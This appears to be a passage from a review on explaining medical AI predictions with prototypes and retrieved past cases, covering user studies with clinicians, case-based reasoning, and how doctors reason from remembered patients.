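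In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) compared the networks' similarity scores with the judgments of people recruited online, 50 for each experiment. Participants rated how similar each prototype was to the part of the bird the network had matched it with. For ProtoTree, a related network with its prototypes arranged in a decision tree, the correlation between participants' ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, or almost no relationship. ProtoPNet's scores aren't comparable between images, so the researchers compared rankings instead and again found no significant agreement.

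The participants also had to judge whether ProtoPNet's predictions were right, without seeing the names of the species. They believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones, so a participant's belief is only weak evidence that a prediction is correct, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. When four possible predictions appeared together, each with its explanation, participants picked the correct one 54.5% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, and the figure for a common type of heat map was 71.2%. The participants were lay people looking at birds, and Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because the full version was complex. Radiologists might do better with films, which they know well.

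### Attempts to close the gap

Many of the later designs that Elhadri and colleagues survey try to make prototypes clearer. ProtoConcepts illustrates each prototype with several patches, so users can see what the patches have in common. LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture. PIP-Net's training encourages prototypes that match human intuition, and the model can abstain when no prototype matches well. XProtoNet lets prototypes vary in size, which suits medical findings that don't fit a fixed square.

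Other designs involve people in training. ProtoPDebug lets users flag prototypes that depend on something irrelevant, then retrains the model to avoid them. Visible shortcuts are easy to flag. For example, when researchers trained PIP-Net on skin lesions, one prototype consisted of coloured patches that appeared only in pictures of harmless lesions. Users would miss compression traces because they can't see them. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) also adapts prototypes to their users, and includes a study with 54 people.

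Elhadri and colleagues conclude that the gap between computed and human similarity is still unresolved, and newer work has not settled how to close it. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports prototypes that look about 17% more like the image in question than those of the best earlier method, as scored by automatic measures of visual similarity rather than by people. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives reason to doubt that closer visual resemblance is enough. Across six general-purpose image models, interpretability was associated with agreeing with people about broad categories, but not about fine visual detail. If the same held for films, sharing the patient's type of abnormality would matter more for a prototype than matching its exact appearance.

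### Prototypes for estimating the age of a fetus

Nicolson and colleagues tested a prototype network with clinicians. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated gestational age, the length of the pregnancy so far, from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads. They normally do this by measuring the head and consulting a growth chart. In the study they had to judge by eye, which none of them had trained to do.

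The researchers adapted ProtoPNet by dividing weeks 13 to 42 into 13 bands, most about two weeks wide, and letting a prototype count towards more than one band. Because 65 prototypes would have been too many to show, they removed small weights until four prototypes accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average. Each clinician estimated the ages three times, at least a day apart, first unaided, then with the model's estimates, and finally with the estimates and the prototypes, which were shown with boxes and heat maps.

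The clinicians' mean error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates, and to 14.3 with the prototypes as well. Chance could easily account for the second improvement (P = 0.6). The model alone had a mean error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would on average have done better by copying its estimates.

The average change was small, but some individual changes were large. With the prototypes, six clinicians improved, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. One of the two who improved most wrote that seeing where the model was looking had increased their trust and understanding. The share of this clinician's estimates that fell within the model's range rose from 49% before the prototypes to 98% afterwards, so much of the gain may have come from deferring to a more accurate model. Deference can't explain all the improvement, because the other clinician who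 gained 7.1 days still agreed with the model only 37% of the time.

One clinician whose error rose by 4.4 days had lost interest in the model's opinion and stopped revealing its predictions. Another, whose error barely changed, found the prototypes confusing because the boxes sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front, while the head in the test image lay in a different position. Hoffmann and colleagues warned about this mismatch. A third clinician wrote that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was all the explanation they needed, which is similar to London's view of aspirin.

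Clinicians who said the prototypes helped tended to improve (a correlation of −0.74 between their ratings and the change in error). But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not have chosen in advance which staff should see prototypes. The clinicians became slightly more confident in their estimates but did not trust the model more, and by the end they were less willing to use machine learning for this task in their own practice.

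With ten participants, the study could have missed a real benefit of a day or two. Participants also always saw the prototypes last, so practice may explain some of the gains, as it may have for the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' 2025 study. The task was unusual too. Clinicians who date pregnancies by measurement may have had little use for explanations based on resemblance, whereas radiologists routinely compare films with examples they remember.

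### Marked regions compared with prototypes

A randomised experiment in 2022 compared two ways of explaining advice on chest radiographs, prototypes and marked regions. The 220 participants were doctors in the United States, 132 of them radiologists and the rest specialists in internal or emergency medicine, and most were still in training. Each read eight films with advice that the researchers had prepared but presented as coming from an AI system. Six pieces of advice were correct and two were wrong. One of the experiment's two factors was the type of explanation. Some doctors saw boxes around the important regions of the patient's film, and others saw a typical film of the suggested diagnosis beside it. Three radiologists had made both kinds of explanation by hand.

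| | Boxes on the patient's film | Typical film for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on the advice when it was correct | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |

Only the difference with correct advice was significant. If both figures are taken at face value, boxes lead to more correct diagnoses whenever the advice is right more than a quarter of the time. Doctors who saw boxes also followed the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests they were not using the boxes mainly to check it. They were not significantly more confident than doctors who saw typical films, and they did not rate the advice as significantly more useful.

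The results also depended on expertise and the system's stated confidence. When the advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes only if the stated confidence was low, and the other doctors only if it was high. The researchers suggest that radiologists were especially sceptical of a typical film shown with low confidence, and that a box shown with high confidence particularly swayed the non-specialists.

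The experiment had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none. It also tested prototypes under favourable conditions, since experts had chosen them without relying on a network's measure of similarity. The mismatch that troubled the sonographers therefore can't explain why prototypes did worse than boxes.

The results for single films suggest another reason, though eight films are too few to be sure. When the advice correctly identified a broken rib, 64% of doctors got the diagnosis right with boxes and 46% with a typical film. For a hiatus hernia, where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. For pneumonia in the right upper lung, they were 94% and 96%. A box shows the doctor where to look for the crack in this patient's rib, while with a picture of someone else's broken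 rib she still has to search for it. Pneumonia shows up as a large white patch in the lung, which she can find without a box.

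## Finding past cases that support a prediction

Software needs only the model's prediction of pneumonia to pick a typical X-ray of the disease, but to find a precedent it has to compare the patient with everyone in an archive and identify who is most similar. Researchers were building programs that reasoned from past cases well before anyone used such cases to explain a neural network.

### The case-based reasoning cycle

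Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by finding a similar solved problem and reusing its solution. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a physician whose patient reminds him of another he treated two weeks earlier. If the two share important symptoms, not just hair colour, he can use the earlier diagnosis and treatment to decide what to do now. Aamodt and Plaza cite psychological research suggesting that both beginners and experts often solve problems this way.

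The process has four steps, which *Towards case-based medical learning in radiological decision making using content-based image retrieval* defines for radiology. With the breathless patient, they might go like this:

1. **Retrieve.** The clinician finds a man from last winter with a similar film, who had pneumonia and recovered on amoxicillin.
2. **Reuse.** She takes over the diagnosis and treatment but changes whatever doesn't fit. If her patient is allergic to penicillin, she chooses another antibiotic.
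3. **Revise.** She sees whether he improves, or asks a senior colleague to check the plan, and corrects it if necessary.
4. **Retain.** The hospital stores his case, with its outcome, for future use.

Aamodt and Plaza consider adaptation (the changes made in the second step) characteristic of case-based reasoning. They also expect a typical case to contain rich information, so a labeled row of numbers would not qualify. Most software that explains a prediction with similar cases does much less. According to Dodge (2022), in *Position*, such explanations involve only retrieval and reuse.

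The last two steps keep the archive trustworthy. If the hospital stored the clinician's first diagnosis without checking it, a mistake about this patient would become a precedent for the next one. If it stored no new cases, the archive would gradually become less representative of the patients who come in.

Past cases can support more than one answer. Aamodt and Plaza mention HYPO, a program for lawyers that used precedents to construct and assess arguments for both sides. A clinician might similarly want to find the best precedent in an archive for pneumonia and the best one against it.

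### Using the model to measure similarity

Any two patients differ in some ways, so a program that retrieves similar cases needs a rule for which differences count. *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods* (Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues, 1999) proposed taking that rule from the trained model. The method uses the model to measure the distance between cases, then finds the training cases closest to the one being explained. It works with neural networks and decision trees, neither of which makes predictions by looking up old cases.

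*How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes a program that finds past cases to support the predictions of a network that predicts whether pneumonia patients will die. Before the network produces an output, it calculates intermediate numbers, known as its hidden layer. The program measures how far the new patient's numbers are from those of every patient in the training data by taking the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

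Suppose each patient has three hidden numbers, and the new patient's are (0.9, 0.2, 0.4). Patient X, at (0.8, 0.2, 0.4), is 0.1 away, and Patient Y, at (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), is 0.5 away. The program will show X, even if Y is the same age and sex as the new patient. X may be closer because both X and the new patient had low blood pressure and were breathing very fast.

The modern version does the same with images by finding the films with the nearest embeddings. Comparing raw pixels would work badly, because if a patient stood two centimetres further to the left, almost every pixel would change even though his lungs had not. A well-trained network's embeddings are mostly unaffected by such shifts, but the network may still match films by the scanner mark.

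Neighbours can sometimes expose a fault of this kind. Keane and Kenny show a network that misread a handwritten 6 as a 0. Its nearest training examples looked like 6s but were labelled 0, which explains the error better than a heat map of the 6 could. A clinician who saw five neighbours with very different lungs and the same mark in the corner might also suspect a fault.

Keane and Kenny list several conditions for neighbours to be a good explanation. The network has to be reasonably accurate, and the measure of distance has to reflect what the network learned. The connection between the neighbours and the new case must not be too complicated, and the user needs enough expertise to see it. In 2019, it was largely unknown whether real users do see the connection. Caruana and colleagues had reported no user trials. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results, read 90 papers in full, and found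 fewer than five that had adequately tested whether cases helped people understand a model.

### Choosing cases for how well they explain

A clinician can't inspect the distance between two cases' hidden-layer activations, because the activations aren't labelled. *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (Nugent and Cunningham, 2005) instead compares cases by their recorded facts and weights each fact according to the model's behaviour.

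Their program first scores how much each fact influenced the prediction, using much the same method as LIME, which came later. It then finds the nearest neighbour among the real training cases, giving more weight to differences in the influential facts.

They demonstrated this with a network that predicted blood alcohol levels. For a 79 kg man who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes, the network predicted a level of 26. The program retrieved the case of a 70 kg man who had drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a measured level of 21. It also listed the second man's longer drinking time and smaller amount as reasons for his lower level, so the user could see why the two figures differed. The program therefore does some of the adaptation that users would have to do themselves if they saw only the similar case.

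The importance of a fact can change from case to case. When someone had drunk nothing, the program calculated that only the amount drunk mattered and correctly ignored a difference in body weight. Nugent and Cunningham thought the explanations were convincing but did not test them on users in that article.

A past case that lies between the new case and the decision boundary, the point where the prediction would change, may be more convincing than the nearest case. Nugent and Cunningham credit this idea to Doyle and colleagues. Suppose a program predicts that a man who drank eight units is over the driving limit. A similar man who was over the limit after six units supports the prediction more strongly than one who was over it after nine, because the new man has drunk more than six. For the breathless patient, a similarly strong case would be someone with a smaller, fainter shadow who still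 had pneumonia.

This argument works only if increasing a factor always shifts the prediction in the same direction. Drinking more alcohol raises the blood alcohol level, but a larger shadow may make pneumonia less likely and a tumour more likely. The argument can also mislead if most other people who drank six units were under the limit, because the reader can't tell that the chosen man is an exception.

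In *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham and Nugent (2009) recommended choosing cases for their usefulness as explanations, because supplying just the nearest neighbour had shortcomings. They acknowledged that a user may not see why a case is relevant if the program found it using knowledge the user lacks.

### What each way of choosing lets the clinician infer

A small example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose the model's embedding has only two numbers, the breathless patient is at (0.6, 0.5), and the archive contains five past patients.

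| Past patient | Position | Distance from the new patient | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.1 | Pneumonia |
| B | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.2 | Not pneumonia |
| C | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.3 | Pneumonia |
| D | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.4 | Not pneumonia |
| E | (0.6, 1.0) | 0.5 | Pneumonia |

The model has predicted pneumonia. Three reasonable rules for choosing precedents give three different displays from the same archive.

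| Rule | Patients shown | With pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| The three nearest | A, B, C | 2 of 3 |
| The three nearest with the predicted label | A, C, E | 3 of 3 |
| The nearest with each label | A, B | 1 of 2 |

If the software shows the three nearest patients, their diagnoses are evidence, because those diagnoses could have been different. The clinician learns that patients like hers have had mixed diagnoses, with pneumonia somewhat more common. But three patients are very few. The share with pneumonia would have been 100% if the software had shown only the nearest patient, 50% with two or four, and 60% with all five.

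Even many neighbours can mislead if the archive has a different mix of patients from the clinic. Suppose 200 of the nearest 300 patients had pneumonia, in an archive where half of all patients did. The odds of pneumonia are 1 in the whole archive and 2 among the neighbours, so a close resemblance doubles the odds. The clinician started from 30%, or odds of 0.43, so her new odds are 0.86, a probability of 46% rather than the 67% on her screen. She shouldn't then adjust the odds again for the flag, because the flag and the neighbours come from the same embedding and she would be double counting.

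If the software shows only patients with the predicted label, she learns nothing from seeing that three out of three had pneumonia, because the selection rule guarantees it. If the model had predicted no pneumonia for the same film, the software would have shown B and D, neither of whom had pneumonia. She can still learn something from how closely the films match. The software showed patient E but left out B and D, who are both closer to her patient. If E's film looks nothing like her patient's, she might suspect that the archive offers little support for the prediction. But she would have to notice this herself while looking at three diagnoses of pneumonia.

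Showing the nearest patient with each label also fixes the diagnoses in advance, but the display is meant for comparison. Her patient is twice as far from B as from A. She can look at both films and judge which one her patient's film resembles more, perhaps using information the model doesn't have, such as B's history of heart failure. She can't tell how common each diagnosis is among similar patients. If the archive contained another fifty pneumonia patients just beyond A, she would see the same two films. Software could fix that by adding a count, such as "64 of the nearest 100 had pneumonia".

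These rules all take the distances as given. Suppose the second number in the embedding mostly reflects how the patient was standing, and a radiologist would give differences in it only a quarter of the weight. With that weighting, B's distance shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05. B, who did not have pneumonia, replaces A as the nearest patient and becomes the best single precedent, although neither the archive nor the breathless patient has changed.

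### Training a model on human judgments of similarity

In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried to make the model's distances between cases better match how similar the cases look to people. They distinguish two uses of past cases. In justification, the software shows its prediction and the nearest case with the predicted label (here, A). In neutral decision support, it shows the nearest case with each label, A and B, and withholds the prediction to avoid swaying the reader.

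Liu and colleagues wanted one embedding that could both classify images and match human perception. A second model trained only to imitate human judgments of similarity would be an easy way to find convincing cases, but they call this persuasion rather than justification, because the examples would have no connection with how the first model made its prediction.

To get it, they showed people a reference image with two others and asked which looked more like it. Training then penalised the model whenever its distances disagreed with the answer:

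penalty = max( distance to the chosen image − distance to the other image + 1, 0 )

If the image people chose is 0.8 away from the reference and the other image is 0.5 away, the penalty is 1.3. The penalty is zero when the chosen image is closer to the reference than the other by at least 1. Liu and colleagues weighted this penalty and the usual classification error equally.

They first tried the method on drawings of two fictional insect species, with a simulated person whose idea of similarity they could control. The new embedding classified the insects perfectly, as an ordinary one did, and the simulated person preferred its examples in 81–97% of comparisons. Extra training data alone did not explain the benefit. When they generated the similarity judgments from the species labels instead, the simulated person was correct 72% of the time with the resulting examples, compared with 90% with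 examples from an ordinary embedding.

Experiments with real people followed. One task was to tell butterflies from moths, using 200 photographs and 4,000 similarity judgments. The other was to tell normal chest radiographs from those showing pneumonia, using 3,166 images and 2,000 similarity judgments. The participants were recruited through an online platform and had no medical training. They saw labelled examples but no predictions.

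| Examples shown | Correct: butterflies and moths | Correct: radiographs |
|---|---|---|
| One random example with each label | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest with each label, ordinary embedding | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest with each label, embedding trained on human judgments | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The ordinary models were about 97% accurate on both tasks, yet their nearest neighbours were no more useful than random examples for reading radiographs, and worse than random for butterflies. A classifier is trained only to separate the classes, so it can place two radiographs close together because both clearly show pneumonia, even if they look quite different to a person. A hospital therefore can't assume that an accurate model will retrieve helpful precedents.

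Liu and colleagues also tried showing the nearest example with the predicted label and the farthest one with the other label. For the breathless patient, that would mean showing A and D and leaving out B. Accuracy on radiographs rose to 90.0% with the new embedding and 77.0% with the ordinary one. They used this method only to test the embeddings and don't recommend it in practice, because it pushes people towards the prediction even when it is wrong. It raised accuracy here because the predictions were nearly always right.

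The results are better evidence for neutral decision support than for justification. When people compared the nearest example of the same class from each embedding, they judged the one from the new embedding to look more like the image in question 53% of the time for butterflies and moths, and 52% for radiographs. The radiograph difference could easily have been chance. The improvement on radiographs therefore probably came from a clearer contrast between the two films on the screen, and a clinician who saw only patient A would not get that contrast.

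It is also unclear how much the method would help radiologists. People without training may match films by the patient's build or posture, whereas a radiologist may care about a faint line at the edge of the heart. A hospital would probably need similarity judgments from its own specialists, which would cost far more than 2,000 answers from online volunteers. The model was also right 97% of the time and the participants only 79%, so they would have done better by copying its predictions if they had seen them.

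### Whether neighbours explain a model that doesn't use them

Dodge thinks developers should generally avoid explaining predictions with similar cases, mainly because such explanations are unsound, meaning that they don't give a true account of the model. Some models do base their predictions on similar cases. A *k*-nearest-neighbours classifier, for example, finds the *k* most similar training cases and predicts the most common label among them, so showing those cases shows how it reached its output. A neural network doesn't work this way, and Dodge once told an interviewer that explaining it as if it did amounted to "lying to people".

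He supports this with an earlier experiment on predicting which defendants would reoffend. He and his colleagues generated explanations stating, for example, that the training set contained "10 individuals identical to Iliana" and that six of them had reoffended. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical people had the label the model predicted, so the explanation contradicted the prediction.

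When similar past cases contradict a model's prediction, the explanation fails an engineer who wants to know how the model works, but it may still help a clinician decide whether to believe a pneumonia flag. If most of the patients who closely resemble hers did not have pneumonia, she has a reason to doubt the flag. Software could eliminate every contradiction by showing only patients with the predicted label, but this would remove the warning without making the explanation any more sound.

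Retrieval from an embedding is also more closely connected to the model than Dodge's criticism suggests. In a typical image network, the last step multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total, which is in log-odds, into a score. Films with nearly the same embedding must therefore get nearly the same score. Suppose the square root of the sum of the squared weights is 5. The total for a neighbour at a distance of 0.1 can then differ by at most 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the breathless patient's film scored 0.82, that neighbour's score must be between 0.73 and 0.88.

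If the model treats two patients alike, the software should state that. It should avoid implying that the model flagged one patient because of the other, which is usually untrue.

Developers who want full soundness can keep the network's embedding but replace the last step with a vote among the nearest neighbours. In the small example, the model would predict pneumonia because A and C outvote B, and showing those three patients would explain its last step exactly. Keane and Kenny describe many systems in which a neural network supplies the features or weights and past cases make the prediction. The embedding is still opaque, as it is in prototype networks.

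Other methods try to trace an output to the training cases responsible for it. The most direct method is to delete a case, retrain the model and see how much the score changes. Retraining a large network for every case would take far too long, so influence functions estimate the change instead. They calculate how the model's parameters would shift if one case counted slightly less in training. The estimate can be poor for deep networks, whose parameters don't always respond smoothly to such changes.

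Tracing answers Dodge's complaint directly because it finds cases that shaped the model. But those cases may be of little use to the clinician. Suppose that deleting patient A would lower the breathless patient's score from 0.82 to 0.81, while deleting a film with the scanner mark and completely different lungs would lower it to 0.78. An engineer would find that film useful because it had more influence on the score, but it isn't a good reason to think that the breathless patient has pneumonia.

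Soundness and informativeness can conflict here, because the precedents likely to add the most information to the flag are patients the model never trained on, and those patients can't have caused its output. The European Society of Radiology's *Can training data help radiologists to open deep learning black box?* proposes a display that could include such patients. It would place the current case among annotated cases from the training data, the validation data or both, and treat close neighbours with the same classification as a sign of high confidence.

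Dodge's second objection is harder to answer. The distance between two cases is informative only if the model's inputs include the relevant facts, and in medicine they often don't. Suppose the breathless patient has heart failure, as patient B did but patient A didn't. If the embedding had a third number, 1 for heart failure and 0 otherwise, B would still be 0.2 away, but A's distance would rise from 0.1 to about 1.0. The pneumonia model can't make this correction because its only input is the film, but a clinician can if the software shows her the patients' records too.

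He adds that people seem to dislike these explanations. In two experiments he cites, one of them his own, participants judged explanations by similar cases less fair than some or all of the alternatives, for decisions such as granting loans. A person who has been refused a loan has good reason to resent being given somebody else's history as an explanation. But these experiments are little evidence of how a doctor who wants to compare two films would react.

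### Image retrieval in hospitals in 2026

Few doctors can yet make that comparison with purpose-built software. Radiologists search hospitals' digital scan archives by matching keywords to the text of old reports, which may be incomplete or omit the relevant detail. Similar-image retrieval would let them search with the image itself. According to *Mind the gap* (Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues, 2026), no commercial system of this kind exists for clinical radiology, and the few prototypes have stayed in universities. AI itself is not the obstacle, since 48% of European radiologists in a 2024 survey said they used it, mainly to detect, classify or report findings. Pathologists have had tools for searching microscope images, such as SMILY and Yottixel, but none is in widespread diagnostic use either.

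One reason is that most archives don't contain verified diagnoses. Spada and colleagues want each retrieved case to have documented follow-up and a diagnosis confirmed by an accepted standard, such as tissue analysis or microbiology. Without these, they warn, even the closest visual match can mislead. If an archive's pneumonia label is based only on a radiologist's reading of the film, the precedent supplies another opinion about a similar image rather than a confirmed outcome.

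Labelling errors also weaken a precedent, and they are not visible in the display. Suppose that 67 of the 100 nearest patients are labelled "pneumonia", that 80% of those patients really had it, and that 10% of the other 33 did too. Then about 54 + 3 = 57 of the 100 patients had pneumonia. The clinician could make this correction only if somebody had checked a sample of the labels.

Similarity also depends on the task. A radiologist making a diagnosis cares about the shape and texture of an abnormality, while one monitoring treatment cares about how its size has changed. In an emergency, the location and urgency of a finding may matter most. Spada and colleagues point out that current systems combine all of this in a single embedding, and that none lets the clinician choose which kind of similarity to search by. The archive would therefore return the same cases for the breathless patient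 whether the clinician was trying to tell pneumonia from heart failure or to judge whether he needed intensive care.

For the second question, images alone may be the wrong thing to compare. Spada and colleagues describe a system built on 18,055 chest radiographs from nine hospitals in the United States and South Korea during the COVID-19 pandemic. The system better predicted which interventions patients would need within 72 hours when it combined the images with the patients' records. Most systems also compare single examinations, although radiologists often need to know how a disease develops. Spada and colleagues propose searching for whole sequences of scans, so that a doctor could find patients whose illness had followed a similar course and see what happened next.

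Richer records make privacy harder to protect. A retrieval system shows one patient's data to another patient's doctor, whereas a flag reveals nothing about other patients. Removing the name may not be enough if the patient had a rare disease or unusual anatomy, and a series of dated scans makes identification even easier. Hospitals often delete the dates for this reason, but this also removes the information needed to compare sequences of scans. Some methods hide the dates but keep the intervals between scans.

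The regulatory path is also unclear because, according to Spada and colleagues, American and European rules suit tools that give a yes-or-no answer, and a ranked list of old cases falls into a grey area. There is also no standard measure of whether a system has retrieved the right cases, so a hospital couldn't easily compare two products if they existed. Spada and colleagues propose first building shared collections of verified cases with follow-up and agreeing on such measures. They would then develop better ways to define similarity, run trials with radiologists at several hospitals, and only after that pilot the systems with patients.

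## How clinicians reason from past cases when they judge a prediction

Every doctor compares new patients with ones she remembers, though few have software that finds similar films. A doctor who sees a past case on a screen therefore weighs it against the cases she already remembers. By the 1980s, psychologists were studying how remembered cases influence doctors, and their results suggest how a displayed case might affect a diagnosis.

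### Illness scripts and familiar patterns

An illness script is a clinician's organised knowledge of how a disease usually goes. A script for pneumonia might cover who tends to get it, what goes wrong in the lungs, and what to expect as a result, such as several days of fever and cough, crackles heard through a stethoscope, and improvement on antibiotics. When a breathless patient describes his week, the clinician recognises the pattern and starts looking for the features he hasn't mentioned. This is quick, but if she settles on the wrong script early, she will look for the wrong things and may give too much weight to findings that fit it.

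*Impact of a clinical scenario on accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation* reports an experiment on how expectations affect diagnosis. Thirty final-year medical students, 15 residents and 15 cardiologists read the same ten electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Each ECG came with a short history that suggested the correct diagnosis, a history that suggested the most plausible alternative, or no history. A correct history raised accuracy by 4% to 12%. Some of that gain is desirable, because a patient's history is evidence, but a misleading history could also influence the reader.

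Besides scripts, which summarise many patients, a doctor may remember one particular patient. In *Influence of Familiar Features on Diagnosis*, Dore, Brooks and colleagues distinguish analytical reasoning, in which a doctor explicitly considers a patient's features, from non-analytical reasoning, in which the doctor unconsciously matches the whole case against earlier ones. They also cite evidence that a single familiar feature can influence a diagnosis. For example, an oddly shaped shadow on an X-ray might remind a doctor of an earlier patient's diagnosis even if the rest of the image is different.

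Matching a new case to past ones is hard to avoid in fields where rules work badly. Dermatologists learn to check a suspicious mole for asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour and a diameter above six millimetres. *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity* notes that these features overlap between types of lesion and vary within each type, so even experts find some diagnoses difficult. It cites research suggesting that expertise here depends more on recognising patterns than on applying rules.

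### Experiments in which one earlier case changed a diagnosis

Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991) report three experiments on this kind of matching in *Role of specific similarity in a medical diagnostic task*. Medical residents and general practitioners saw some cases of skin disease and later diagnosed others. They did better on a new case if it resembled one they had seen. An earlier case of the same disease helped less if it looked different.

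That comparison matters because, if the earlier case had only put the name of the disease into participants' minds, it should have helped equally with every new case of that disease. The name was also available to everyone, since the questions were multiple-choice and always included the right answer. The effect of similarity persisted when the test came two weeks after the earlier case. It did not clearly differ between participants who gave a quick first impression and those who had to argue for alternative diagnoses before choosing. According to *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning*, similarity to a specific earlier case accounts for about 30% of diagnosis in dermatology studies.

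A remembered case can also mislead. In *Effect of prior examples on rule-based diagnostic performance*, Allen, Brooks and colleagues (1988) found that when people learned explicit rules for diagnosing skin disease, the particular examples used in teaching had a substantial biasing effect on their accuracy. Experience does not remove the problem. Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) found that expert dermatologists still made a significant share of their errors on slides that residents found relatively easy. This fits better with the idea that experts recognise patterns quickly, and sometimes confuse a new case with a similar old one, than with the idea that they have simply mastered more complicated rules. Hatala, Norman and Brooks note in *Influence of a Single Example on Subsequent Electrocardiogram Interpretation* that theories of this kind predict that earlier cases should affect other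 visual diagnoses too.

Beginners may gain more than experienced clinicians from comparing a new case with similar past ones. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman trained 12 medical students who had not yet worked with patients, then tested them on new cases. The students did better when they relied on resemblance to the training cases, especially if the new case was atypical, whereas residents did better when they reasoned from features. The student sample is too small to base a teaching policy on, but the result gives reason to expect that the same display of past cases could help a student and do little for a consultant.

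None of these experiments used retrieval software. If cases shown by such software affect people in the same way, a misleading match could influence a clinician's diagnosis of another patient two weeks later. Software that asked the clinician to consider alternatives might not prevent this, since arguing for alternatives did not noticeably weaken the effect in Brooks and colleagues' experiments.

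### Evidence-based medicine and records of similar patients

In evidence-based medicine, doctors are expected to base their decisions on the most reliable research available. Systematic reviews of randomised trials usually rank at the top, and reports of single cases near the bottom. A patient who recovered after a treatment might have recovered without it, and doctors are more likely to remember and publish surprising cases than ordinary ones.

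Trials leave out many patients, particularly those with several diseases at once. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) quotes a doctor who called a specialised intensive-care unit "an evidence-free zone" but still had to treat the patients there.

In 2011, Jennifer Frankovich and two colleagues at Stanford described using past cases to decide how to treat a 13-year-old girl with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. She had complications that seemed to put her at risk of blood clots. Drugs that prevent clots can cause bleeding, and the doctors found no study that settled whether to give them to her. They searched their hospital's electronic records and found 98 children with lupus, ten of whom had developed clots. Clots were more common among the children with complications like hers, so the doctors gave her the drugs. She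 did not develop a clot, but they admitted that they might never know whether the decision had been right.

Three years later, Christopher Longhurst and colleagues proposed a "green button" in the electronic record that would let any doctor ask what had happened to similar patients. Searching records differs from remembering one vivid patient because the Stanford doctors knew how many children had not developed clots, which doctors can rarely recall from memory. They still had no randomised comparison, so they couldn't be sure the treated and untreated children had been alike in other respects.

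In *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers on software for health professionals and interviewed 12 of its potential users. They describe comparing an individual patient with a group of patients as an established convention in medicine. The difficulty is deciding when the comparison is fair.

### Four tests of a precedent

A past case is a good reason to judge the present one in the same way if it passes four tests.

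1. The features that the two patients share matter to the outcome.
2. Somebody has confirmed the past patient's outcome.
3. The cases shown are representative of all the similar ones.
4. Nothing the clinician knows about her patient sets him apart.

Participants in *Evaluation of a clinical decision support system for rare diseases* applied the first test when they said what they wanted to see about similar patients. They considered a patient's date of birth irrelevant and the age at diagnosis highly relevant. One said that atypical forms of Parkinson's disease look much alike at any one moment, so a doctor has to know how the symptoms developed to tell them apart. A developer can do much of what the first three tests require by choosing the features, checking the diagnoses and using a fair rule for selecting cases, but only someone who knows the patient can apply the fourth.

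A vividly remembered case can pass some tests and fail others. Suppose the clinician once treated a breathless man for pneumonia and he died the next day of a blood clot in the lung, which a post-mortem confirmed. Sudden breathlessness is relevant to the diagnosis, so the case passes the first two tests. But he is one of perhaps 200 similar patients she has seen, and if none of the others had a clot, the rate was 0.5%. She remembers him because he died. His case is a good reason to consider a clot and perhaps to order a quick diagnostic test, since missing one can be fatal, but it is a poor reason to believe that her present patient probably has one. If her present patient has had a fever for five days, which the other man had not, the case also fails the fourth test.

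With a rare disease, a handful of past cases may be the best evidence a clinician has. Suppose the archive contains five patients with the same genetic disorder, and four of them improved on a certain drug. A genetic test can reliably confirm the disorder, and the shared mutation is probably relevant to whether the drug works. But five patients are too few to estimate the drug's success rate precisely. Even if they were a fair sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to over 99% (a 95% confidence interval). They may not be a fair sample, because mild cases of rare diseases often go undiagnosed. The clinician might reasonably try the drug if it is safe and there is no alternative, but she shouldn't tell the patient that it works 80% of the time.

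The third kind of case is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose the breathless patient has asthma, and a search of the archive returns 50 past patients with both asthma and pneumonia, of whom 48 survived. That survival rate is not a good reason to treat him on an ordinary ward, because 45 of the 50 went straight to intensive care, where 44 survived. Only five stayed on a ward, where four survived, and those five were probably the mildest cases, or their doctors would have moved them. Aggressive treatment also explained the low death rate among asthmatics in Caruana and colleagues' data.

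These precedents could easily pass the first three tests. They fail the fourth because the clinician plans to treat the patient differently, even if he is just like the others. A display of past patients should therefore include how doctors treated them. If it shows only diagnosis and survival, it could be dangerous in exactly the cases where survival was best.

### Two studies of doctors thinking aloud

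The tests describe what a careful reader would ask, but researchers have also studied what doctors actually do by asking them to talk through their decisions while using software. Two such studies concern sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Later they may give diuretics to remove excess fluid. Doctors often have to judge for themselves how much of each to give, and nobody can be certain afterwards which choice was right.

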